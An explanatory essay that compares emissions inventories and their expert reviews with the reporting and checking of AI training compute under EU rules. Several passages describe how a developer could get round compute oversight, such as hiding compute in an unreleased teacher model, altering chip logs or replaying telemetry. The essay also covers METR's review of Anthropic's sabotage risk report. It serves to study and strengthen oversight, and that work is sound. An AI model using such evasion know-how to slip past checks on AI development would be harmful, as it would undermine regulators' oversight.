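| Total FLOP | Whether a training run crossed a threshold | Outsiders have to guess the utilisation |
| Megawatts of IT power | Whether a site could run the chips declared there | Same power, different chips |
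| Effective compute | A developer's own decision about when to test a model | Depends on secret methods and the choice of tests |

Checkers will learn most by checking the same declaration in several units. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, so a company that says it runs 50,000 of them at full load needs about 105 megawatts. If the site's IT equipment can draw only 60 megawatts, the declared number or type of chip is wrong, or some of the chips are at another site.

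## Drawing the reporting boundary

A company can report its training compute in a sensible unit, calculate it correctly and still mislead people if the figure covers only a small part of the computing behind the model. Emissions totals can mislead in the same way.

### What a national total leaves out

The United Kingdom has two official figures for its 2023 emissions, 384 million and 699 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The lower figure covers emissions within the country's borders, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office. The higher one covers emissions from what people in the UK consume, wherever it was made. To get the higher figure, statisticians take the emissions from production, subtract those from exports and add those from imports, according to Defra's *UK and England's Carbon Footprint Summary of Methods 2026* (2026). No country has to report consumption-based emissions.

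The choice of boundary also affects the trend. The UK's emissions within its borders fell by 51% between 1990 and 2023, but its consumption emissions fell by only 24%. This is probably partly because Britain now imports many goods it used to make. Defra's *Carbon footprint for the UK and England to 2022* (2025) reports that emissions from producing the UK's imports were 56% higher in 2022 than in 1996.

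The lower total also omits the fuel that international flights and ships take on in Britain. That fuel produced 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, equal to 11% of the national total, according to DESNZ's *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* (2026). Britain's share of a flight from London to New York depends on how the emissions are divided, so UNFCCC rules keep such fuel out of national totals, and countries report it separately as a "memo item". EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), a set of independent estimates from the Joint Research Centre, puts international aviation and shipping together at 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, more than all but four countries.

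Military emissions are harder to find. Governments may list military fuel under its own headings but don't have to. In *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of war, gave only six countries a "fair" rating for the accessibility of their data in 2025. *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, by CEOBS researcher Alexander, estimates that militaries produce 5.5% of global emissions. China's entry for military fuel is "not occurring", which can't be true of the world's second-largest military spender. Russia reports its military's emissions together with those of other government agencies, and the combined figure fell to 15 million tonnes in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, then rose to 42 million in 2023. Readers of such entries can't tell whether a government left the fuel out of its total or put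 it under another heading.

### The final run and the work before it

AI developers and commentators most often quote the compute for the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models they never release.

Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research compute went to final training runs. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion a year for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put research compute at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of that total.

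Both figures are uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the main model of that period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these ranges gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the broad conclusion seems to hold.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of that spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Z.ai's disclosure has its own boundary problem because it covers fees for rented computing but not the cost of hardware the company owns.

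These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them buys less arithmetic. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs with a 10% share of spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

Like the UK's emissions, AI development can show different trends under different boundaries. Epoch AI has pointed out that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's total compute spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, based on Epoch AI's figure of about $50 billion for 2026, which is roughly triple the 2025 budget. Anyone who tracked only the training compute of OpenAI's main models would have thought the company's effort was slowing down.

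### What counts under the EU rules

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the most detailed official answer to what counts as training compute. To check whether a model has crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its developer adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from exceptions the Commission lists. Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and they count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

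**Experiments and failed runs.** Developers can leave out work that improved the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This includes exploratory research, failed attempts to generate data, and presumably any training run that the developer abandoned but learned from. If the spending estimates above are right, this exception could remove most of a company's research compute from the count.

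**Reinforcement learning.** Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pre-training. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. Both stages change the model, so both count under the EU rules, but a company that quotes only its pre-training compute omits the second. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model. This was a guess about 2024 models, and the share may be much larger now. Chips also run less efficiently during reinforcement learning, so each FLOP takes more chip time. The developer need not count the compute used to train any separate model that scores the attempts.

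**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. Unless the data are public, they have to count the compute used to generate it, including the samples they discarded. Those samples can add a lot of compute. For each of a model's adjustable numbers, training takes roughly six operations per token and generation takes about two. If a developer keeps one sample in ten, it uses about 20 operations on generation for every six it uses to train a model of the same size on the samples it kept.

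**Distillation** means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger "teacher". The compute for generating the teacher's answers counts if the developer keeps them private, but the compute for training the teacher does not. The omitted compute can be many times larger than the declared figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that became famous for costing $6 million. DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling its stronger R1 model, and the $6 million doesn't cover training R1.

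**Merged and fine-tuned models.** A developer that combines existing models, or starts from one, has to count the compute used to make them when checking whether the new model crosses the threshold. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could add almost 10^25 FLOP and stay below that limit.

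**Rented compute.** The Commission's formula starts from the number of chips used, regardless of who owns them or which country they are in. An inventory of chips by owner would have shown close to zero for OpenAI in 2024, because it owned hardly any AI chips. A national inventory that stopped at the border would miss work that the country's companies ran abroad and include work that foreign companies ran inside the country.

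**Inference for research.** Developers run finished models to test them, and increasingly to write code and carry out experiments. Tests that only diagnose problems don't count. It is less clear whether exploratory research by an AI agent counts, since the exception is for lessons that humans learn. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much compute research inference uses.

Some work excluded from a developer's declaration still shows up on an electricity meter. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and developers can leave these repeated calculations out of the declaration. Full recalculation would add about a third to the arithmetic, so an inspector who compared an honest declaration with the chips' activity might suspect undeclared work.

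### A wider set of rules

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would have developers count much more. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system, whether or not the work was strictly necessary.
2. Leave out what it cost to produce open resources that already existed and that the developer got for free.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
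4. Accept reasonable estimates where developers can't get exact figures.
5. Require an itemized report that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The exemption for open resources makes sense because anyone can start from them, but a developer could exploit it by publishing a half-trained model, downloading it again and counting only the rest of the training. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, say within six months.

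The proposed exemption for safety work is meant to avoid discouraging it, but much of what developers call safety work also makes models more capable. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a form auditors could check. Separate thresholds for cost and compute make it harder to stay under the limit by substituting one for the other. For example, a developer could replace data written by people, which cost a lot of money but take no compute, with data written by a model, which are cheap but take a lot of compute.

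The biggest disagreement with the Commission is over distillation. Casper and colleagues praised the Commission for counting teacher models in a draft of the EU guidelines, but the final version excludes them.

### One model under three boundaries

Suppose a company announces that it trained its new model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows all the work behind the model, in units of 10^24 FLOP. It treats the AI agents' work as exploratory research that the EU rules exclude.

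| Work | Pre-training only | EU rules | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the released model: 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning: 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data: 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Training an unreleased teacher: 30 | – | – | 30 |
| Failed runs and experiments: 20 | – | – | 20 |
| AI agents doing research: 4 | – | – | 4 |
| Safety tests: 0.5 | – | – | – |
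| **Total** | **6** | **9.5** | **63.5** |

The announcement is accurate for pre-training, but the whole project used more than ten times as much compute. Under the EU rules, the model's estimated compute is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. If the true figure is 30% higher than this estimate, about 12.4 × 10^24, the model is above the threshold. The teacher, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above it, but readers can't tell from the company's figure for the released model that the teacher exists.

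### The case for a narrow boundary

Research is much harder to assign to a model than a final training run, which has a beginning and an end and for which the developer keeps logs. If a team spends a year on a technique that the company then uses in four models, somebody has to decide how much of that year to count toward each. Casper and colleagues accept that some of these cases will stay ambiguous, and acknowledge that detailed accounts burden companies and could expose sensitive information.

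A wide boundary can also lead to double counting. If the company in the example distilled a second model from the same teacher, both project totals would include the teacher's 30 × 10^24 FLOP, and a regulator who added the totals would overstate the company's computing by that amount.

The narrow figure is arguably better for some purposes too. A failed experiment doesn't make the released model more dangerous. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor that learns which ideas worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The final run may therefore be a better guide to what it would take to copy the model. The project total is more useful for judging how much effort a company is putting into AI development.

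The best reply is that a developer can report the omitted work separately, as countries do with international aviation fuel. It would declare a narrow total and then list its experiments, teacher models and research inference, entering each teacher once alongside the models distilled from it. To protect secrets, it could give the breakdown only to a regulator. Britain's experience is encouraging. Its national total excludes international aviation and shipping emissions, but it has estimates of them going back to 1990, and in 2021 the government decided to include its share of them in the carbon budget for 2033–37. These extra entries should be compulsory, though, or they may end up as patchy as the reporting of military emissions.

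Listing all uses of compute would also make the declaration easier to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a cloud company can estimate how much compute a customer used without knowing what it was for, and that this total is an upper limit for any single job. If a developer declares only a final run, a checker who finds that it used ten times as much compute learns little, because experiments and serving customers could easily account for the rest. If the developer declares every use, the amounts should add up to roughly the total compute its chips performed, and the developer would need to explain a large shortfall.

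Separate reporting still leaves an incentive to shift work outside the boundary. Britain reports emissions from international flights, but its targets under the Paris Agreement still exclude them. Similarly, a developer whose legal duties depended only on the narrow total could avoid them by putting more of its compute into a teacher and less into the model it releases. Regulators could respond by setting a second threshold for the whole project, or by counting teachers' compute toward the narrow total. The Commission has left room for that by saying its list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

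## Estimating with methods of different quality

Once a developer knows which work to count, it still has to estimate the amount, and the estimate depends on how much the estimator knows. People who compile emissions reports have this problem with nearly every source, so the IPCC's guidelines set out when the lowest of their three tiers of methods is good enough and when a source needs a better one.

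### One cow at three tiers

Cattle belch methane as they digest their food. Farmers don't measure it, so compilers have to estimate it.

At Tier 1, the compiler multiplies the number of animals by a default factor for the region. The default for a dairy cow in Western Europe is 117 kilograms of methane a year.

At Tier 2, the compiler works out a factor for the country's own herd. The cows' weight, milk yield and diet show how much energy they eat. Roughly 6.5% of that energy leaves the cow as methane, and a kilogram of methane holds 55.65 megajoules (MJ). For a cow that eats 250 MJ a day:

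250 × 0.065 × 365 ÷ 55.65 ≈ 107 kg of methane a year

At Tier 3, the compiler uses detailed models or measurements. Yan, Woods and colleagues, in *Development of Tiers 2 and 3 methane emission factors for enteric fermentation*, drew on methane measurements from more than 900 dairy cows at a research institute in Northern Ireland, along with smaller numbers of beef cattle and sheep. They then compared all three tiers (in kilograms of methane per animal per year):

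| Animal | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cow | 117 | 106.8 | 109.5 |
| Holstein-Friesian heifer, under 1 year | 57 | 29.7 | 33.3 |
| Holstein-Friesian heifer, 1–2 years | 57 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Ewe | 8 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

The Tier 1 default is quite accurate for dairy cows. For a million cows, the Tier 1 estimate exceeds the Tier 2 estimate by 10,200 tonnes of methane, or about 286,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. For calves, the default is nearly double what it should be, because one default covers all cattle other than dairy cows. It is too low for yearlings, so some of the error cancels in a mixed herd, but Yan and colleagues still warn of considerable systematic errors in national totals.

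A fixed factor also means the estimate changes only when the number of animals does. CCAFS's *UNFCCC guidance*, from a research program on climate and farming, points out that Tier 1 therefore can't show the effect of measures to cut emissions. A government that paid farmers to use better feed would see no benefit in its inventory until it moved up a tier.

### Where compilers spend their effort

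Better methods cost money, so compilers first identify the key categories, the sources that matter most to the total or its trend. They rank the sources by size and add them up until they reach 95% of the total. Suppose power stations emit 50% of a country's total, road transport 25%, cattle 12%, cement 9% and landfills 4%. The first four add up to 96%, so all but landfills are key categories. A similar calculation for the trend can identify a small source that is growing fast. The Paris rules let developing countries that need flexibility stop at 85%.

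Key categories should normally get Tier 2 or 3. Within a key livestock category, compilers can concentrate on the species that emit the most. The GHG Management Institute's *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance* recommends Tier 2 for any species that produces at least 25–30% of the category's emissions. A country that uses Tier 1 for a key category because it lacks data should show that it is taking steps to collect the data. According to the IPCC, a country making its first inventory starts with Tier 1 and uses the results to decide which sources need more work.

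A livestock census and a table of defaults are enough for that first estimate, even in a poorly equipped country. The drawback is that figures of very unequal quality appear in the same inventory table. Two countries with identical heifer calves could report 57 and 30 kilograms per animal. Inventories name the method used for each source, but people who quote the totals rarely mention it.

Compilers also attach an uncertainty range to each figure. When they multiply two inputs whose errors are independent, they take the square root of the sum of the squared percentage uncertainties. If a country knows its number of cows to within 5% and the methane per cow to within 40%, the result is uncertain by √(5² + 40²) ≈ 40.3%. A perfect cattle census would only reduce this to 40%, so the country should spend its money on better estimates of methane per cow.

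When methods improve, old figures need to change too. The IPCC's default methane factor for Western European dairy cows rose from 100 kilograms in its 1996 guidelines to 117 in its 2006 guidelines. A country that switched factors partway through its records would show a sudden 17% rise in methane from the same number of cows. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Time Series Consistency*, which reproduces IPCC guidance, warns that such a trend reflects changes in method as well as real changes in emissions. Compilers therefore recalculate earlier years with the new method. This takes judgment, because cows did give more milk over the period, and applying 117 to every past year could hide a real increase in methane per cow.

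### Three tiers for a training run

AI has no official tiers, but the same division would work:

| Tier | What the estimate uses | Who could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public facts and default values | Anyone |
| 2 | The developer's own data for the run, such as chip-hours, tokens and average utilisation | An auditor with the developer's records |
| 3 | Logs or meter readings made while the chips were working | An auditor who also trusts the instruments |

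The higher tiers should be more accurate, but they are harder for outsiders to check. A precise Tier 3 figure from a dishonest developer is less useful than a rough Tier 1 figure that anyone can recalculate. Checkers would want both kinds of figure, with the tier stated next to each number.

Key-category analysis applies well to AI development. In the invented project from the previous section, the unreleased teacher model and the failed runs and experiments account for 79% of the compute. A 30% error in estimating the compute for the failed runs and experiments alone would be as large as the released model's whole pre-training run, which developers measure most carefully.

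Estimators have two formulas for training compute. The parameter formula needs only the model's size and the amount of training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Of the six operations, about two go into running the model and four into working out how to adjust it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this formula to compare open models from several developers.

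The hardware formula is the one used earlier for the made-up run on 10,000 chips:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Few developers publish enough to try both formulas on a large model. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

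6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

The paper's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

For the hardware formula, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. (The card also shows 39.3 million hours, but that covers three models.) The company used up to 16,384 chips, which would need at least 78 days to work that long. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers that Meta used. With 35% utilisation:

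30.84 million × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 ≈ 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP

The match is less impressive than it looks, because 35% is the value that makes the formulas agree. But separate evidence supports that figure. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43% while training was running, and the chips spent just over 90% of the time on useful training. Multiplying the two gives roughly 34–39%.

The model card also reports 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the run. Emissions for all three models on the card come out at about 0.29 kilograms per chip-hour, so Meta evidently calculated them from the same hours, and the figure doesn't provide a third check.

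An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range at 20–60%. For Llama, that gives between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Although wide, this range lies entirely between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American states' threshold of 10^26. A Tier 1 estimate is therefore enough to show which side of each threshold the model falls on, and a regulator could save its effort for models closer to a threshold.

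Llama is also an unusually easy case. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues report that the formulas typically differ by a factor of about 1.4, so a developer that changed formulas between two models could appear to have increased its training compute by 40% when it hadn't. The developer should keep the inputs for old runs as well as the totals, so that the totals can be recalculated.

### Where the formulas mislead

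**Sparse models.** Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the parameter formula is correct only if it counts those active parameters. For a model that uses 40 billion of its 600 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

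The formula uses the number of tokens the model processed, which can be far more than the dataset contains when training repeats the data. One model in the European Commission's examples processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

**Long texts.** The formula leaves out the work a model does to compare the tokens in a text with one another. This work per token grows with the length of the text. About 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, and a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% above the simple result. A model trained mostly on long texts would need the detailed calculation.

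Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the best 2 trillion. Writing the attempts takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^24. Putting only the training tokens into the formula would miss more than half of the computation. The hardware formula includes all of it, but chips run less efficiently at this stage, so a default utilisation taken from pre-training would make the estimate too high. Erben and colleagues say that developers other than DeepSeek have disclosed little about this stage.

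### What the EU accepts

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe both formulas but accept any method that meets their 30% margin. The guidelines allow this margin partly because developers may have to report before training ends. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

A 30% margin is smaller than the typical gap between the two formulas' estimates. If one formula gives 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the other gives 1.26 × 10^25, a developer near the threshold has an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate, and the guidelines don't require it to calculate both.

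One of the Commission's own examples shows how far wrong a default can be. It is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that trained for 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the parameter formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model on the list. The description seems to fit Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* estimates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. If it is the same model, either the chips ran at about 4% of their peak or they spent much of their time on work that the parameter formula leaves out. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose and which it chose partly on the basis of these examples.

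Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the harmonic mean, an average that leans toward the lower number. If the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, they would treat that as evidence of false reporting. The Commission's example might well fail that test without anyone having lied, so regulators should probably ask questions about a mismatch before treating it as evidence of false reporting.

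Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a careful liar could also invent inputs that make both formulas agree. They prefer the hardware formula for regulation, partly because a cloud company's records can confirm chip-hours. The parameter formula depends on the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers guard more closely and outsiders can rarely confirm.

### Defaults that reward disclosure

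IPCC defaults aim to be neither too high nor too low. That suits countries that lack data, but a similar default for AI would give a developer with something to hide no reason to reveal more. A regulator could instead assume the worst case until the developer shows otherwise. The EU does something similar in its carbon market, where companies with missing data must use a cautious estimate.

Erben and colleagues suggest one such default for chips that handle several number formats at once: use the peak speed for the smallest format, even though this may overstate the compute. A regulator could extend the idea to anything a developer keeps secret. For Llama 3.1 405B it would work like this:

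| What the developer has shown | What the regulator assumes | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours only | 8-bit peak, 60% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Also that it trained in 16-bit | 60% utilisation | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Also a measured utilisation of 41% | No lost time | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Also logs showing 10% lost time | Nothing further | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Based on chip-hours alone, the model would count as above 10^26 FLOP. Evidence of the number format, which is not very secret, would bring it below that.

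This seems a good rule for thresholds, provided the default is close to the worst realistic case. If the default utilisation were 35%, a developer that achieved 50% would gain by not reporting its figure. Whether the default should be high or low also depends on the claim. A company that boasts of its computing power to investors would benefit from a high default, so a checker of that claim should assume low utilisation.

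Cautious figures shouldn't be added into totals, though. If a regulator added up worst-case estimates for twenty developers, the sum would mostly reflect how secretive they were. A declaration should therefore include both a best estimate for use in totals and a cautious one for checking against legal limits.

### Chip readings as a shared standard

For Tier 3, the easiest data to get are telemetry, the readings that chips already take of their own power draw, clock speed, temperature and memory use. Software can collect these readings every second with almost no effect on the chips' work.

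One proposal is for publicly funded computing centers to publish telemetry from training runs whose details are known. A natural place to start would be Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, where researchers develop the open model Apertus. An international body could later use the results to develop a common measurement standard.

Satellite navigation inspired the proposal. After Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, it took volunteers no more than roughly two months to build a public network to monitor the satellites. But Galileo's satellites broadcast to everyone, while chip readings stay inside the data center unless the operator releases them. The operator's software also reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could alter them or replay old ones. A voluntary scheme would mostly cover organizations that nobody suspects, and companies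 might cite their participation to argue against stricter checks.

Even so, published readings could improve estimates for AI runs that nobody has measured, as measurements of cows in Northern Ireland improved the methane factors for unmeasured herds. Runs with known parameters, tokens and chip-hours would show what utilisation to expect from a given chip on a given kind of job, including small models and reinforcement learning, where current defaults are weakest. These known runs are essential because a chip can draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic, so a power reading alone doesn't give a FLOP total.

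Using telemetry to check a developer that might cheat would also require chips that sign their readings, monitoring software that the operator can't alter, and some way to handle the volume of data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period of training, about one every three hours. Erben and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a hardware failure roughly every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Averages would be easier to read, but they would also make it easier to hide a small job among the rest.

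## Expert review without penalties

An estimate that comes with its inputs and method can still be wrong, so someone other than its author has to check it for mistakes. Under the Paris Agreement, teams of outside experts check the reports that countries file.

### How a Paris review works

Governments nominate the reviewers, many of whom compile inventories in their own countries. Before serving, reviewers must complete a training program with courses such as the UNFCCC's *General and cross-cutting issues of the GHG inventory review* (2023). The UNFCCC secretariat picks each team from this pool and appoints two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Nobody may review the country that nominated them.

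The team starts with the country's report and tables and any earlier reviews. The process then goes roughly like this:

1. The reviewers read the report and send the country their first questions.
2. They work together for a week, in the country, at a central location or remotely. They ask more questions and tell the country which problems they have found so far.
3. Within two months of that week, they send the country a draft of their findings.
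4. The country has a month to comment, or three months if it is a developing country that needs the leeway.
5. The team finishes its report within another month, and the secretariat publishes it.

The whole process should take no more than a year.

Suppose the reviewers notice that a country's reported landfill methane fell by 30% in a year although the amount of rubbish stayed the same. The country may have installed gas collectors and forgotten to mention them, or a compiler may have mistyped a number. If the country can't explain the drop, the team writes a recommendation when the rules require an explanation, or an "encouragement" when they only advise one. The country should explain in its next report how it responded, and the next review team checks.

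The rules require this review to be "facilitative" and "non-punitive". It is meant to help the country report better next time, and a country that ignores the advice faces nothing worse than seeing the same point in its next review. A separate committee can look into a country that files nothing, but about the strongest thing it can do is publish a finding that the report is missing. Nearly two years after the deadline, more than 50 parties still hadn't filed their first report, though some of them were poor countries and small islands that may file at their discretion.

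### Kyoto's penalties

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialized countries and gave its reviewers more power. If a country left out an emissions source or estimated it badly, and didn't fix the problem when asked, the review team could replace the figure with its own. The team had to err against the country, so it chose a high figure for a year that counted toward the target and a low one for the base year, from which cuts were measured. The worst-case defaults suggested for secretive AI developers work on the same principle.

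Kyoto also had a Compliance Committee, whose enforcement branch could suspend a country's right to trade emission allowances. In 2008 it suspended Greece, a punishment that Reuters called unprecedented (*Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading*).

Greece's environment ministry had no team to compile the inventory. It had hired the National Observatory of Athens to do it, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. The contract ran out in early 2007, and the ministry arranged no replacement. Reviewers who examined Greece's first Kyoto report raised the problem, which reached the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee on 31 December 2007. The committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) records that the enforcement branch held a hearing in March 2008 and confirmed on 17 April that Greece had broken the rules.

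The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* lists the unresolved problems behind the decision as the upkeep of the Greek reporting system, the competence of its staff and its capacity to deliver on time. The decision didn't depend on a false figure. Greece submitted a plan in July, the branch asked for a better one in October, and the committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) restored Greece's trading rights on 13 November.

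So the penalty seems to have worked fairly quickly. The case also suggests that failures are easiest to punish when they can be proved at a hearing. It is much easier to establish at a hearing whether a country has people who can compile an inventory than whether its estimate of landfill methane was honest.

Penalties made the reviewers' job harder. Once their judgment could cost a country money, it mattered whether every team was equally strict. In 2008 the Compliance Committee said it was concerned that inconsistency and a shortage of experts could seriously compromise the reviews. Having an enforcement branch also didn't guarantee that countries filed on time. Luxembourg was nearly three years late with a required report, and the committee could do little more than note this "with increasing concern".

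Countries could also avoid the penalties by staying out of the protocol or leaving it. The United States never ratified it. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave and so escaped any penalty for missing the target.

### What reviews change

The evidence that review improves the numbers is weak. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, estimated how long reviews took by surveying roughly 200 reviewers and staff. Based on 46 replies, reviewing one country's inventory took about 150 working days if the team visited the country and 83 if it didn't. Reviews of about 40 developed countries took some 4,000 working days a year.

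Pulles, himself a lead reviewer, then compared five successive official estimates of each country's 2008 emissions, from inventories filed between 2010 and 2014. Excluding land use, most changes to a sector's figure were between 0.03% and 3%, and decreases were as common as increases. National totals are typically uncertain by 3–8%, so the new figures were almost always within the margin of error of the old ones. Review had not measurably made the totals more accurate.

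Reporting on land use was much worse. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported in some filings that their land absorbed carbon in 2008 and in others that it released carbon that year. Successive review teams accepted these reversals. Pulles suspects that the IPCC's guidance on land use was more at fault than the reviewers.

Countries also do not always follow the reviewers' advice. Review reports on developed countries' inventories list problems that a country has left unfixed through at least three reviews in a row.

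The reviews may still have been useful. The countries in the study had been under review since the early 2000s and may have fixed their worst errors before 2010. Governments may also take more care with their filings because they expect questions, an effect that comparing successive filings can't detect. Pulles thinks the reviews improved documentation, built confidence and deterred cheating, but he doesn't measure any of these effects. The even mix of increases and decreases is slightly reassuring, because if reviewers had kept uncovering hidden emissions, most corrections would have been increases. But the same pattern would appear if reviewers never found the emissions that were hidden.

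Pulles proposed that reviewers stop pursuing any problem that would change a country's total by less than a third or a half of the uncertainty in that total. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes, give or take 5%, they would ignore anything smaller than about 7 or 10 million tonnes. This would save a lot of work, and a similar rule would make sense for training compute, where nobody can estimate the total to within a few percent. But if the tolerance is published, anyone who wants to cheat will know how much they can hide.

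The work each review takes matters more now that nearly all countries have to report. At 83 working days each, the 112 finished reviews of first Paris reports would have taken about 9,300 working days. The actual total may well be higher, since Paris reviews also cover climate targets and finance.

### What reviewers miss

Pulles stresses that reviewers check a report against the agreed rules, not against independent measurements. They are good at finding a missing emissions source, a total that doesn't add up or a method that changed partway through the record. They may also notice that the coal use reported in the inventory doesn't match the country's energy statistics.

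Expert reviewers are much less likely to catch a lie that a government has told consistently. If a ministry understates coal use by 10% in both its energy statistics and its emissions inventory, the two will agree and the review will probably find nothing wrong. An AI developer could do the same by altering its chip logs before calculating its training compute. Reviewers who worked only from the developer's records would get the same false total, however carefully they checked the arithmetic.

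### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing in AI so far to a Paris Agreement review. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examines the arguments in the reports Anthropic writes on the risks from its own models.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review, a weakness that Paris reviewers share.

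METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, finding that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was little use as evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement would recognize this criticism, since it concerns whether the evidence supports the claim.

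METR had far more access for a later assessment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team's six members had company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on matters such as training compute and staff numbers. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

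METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

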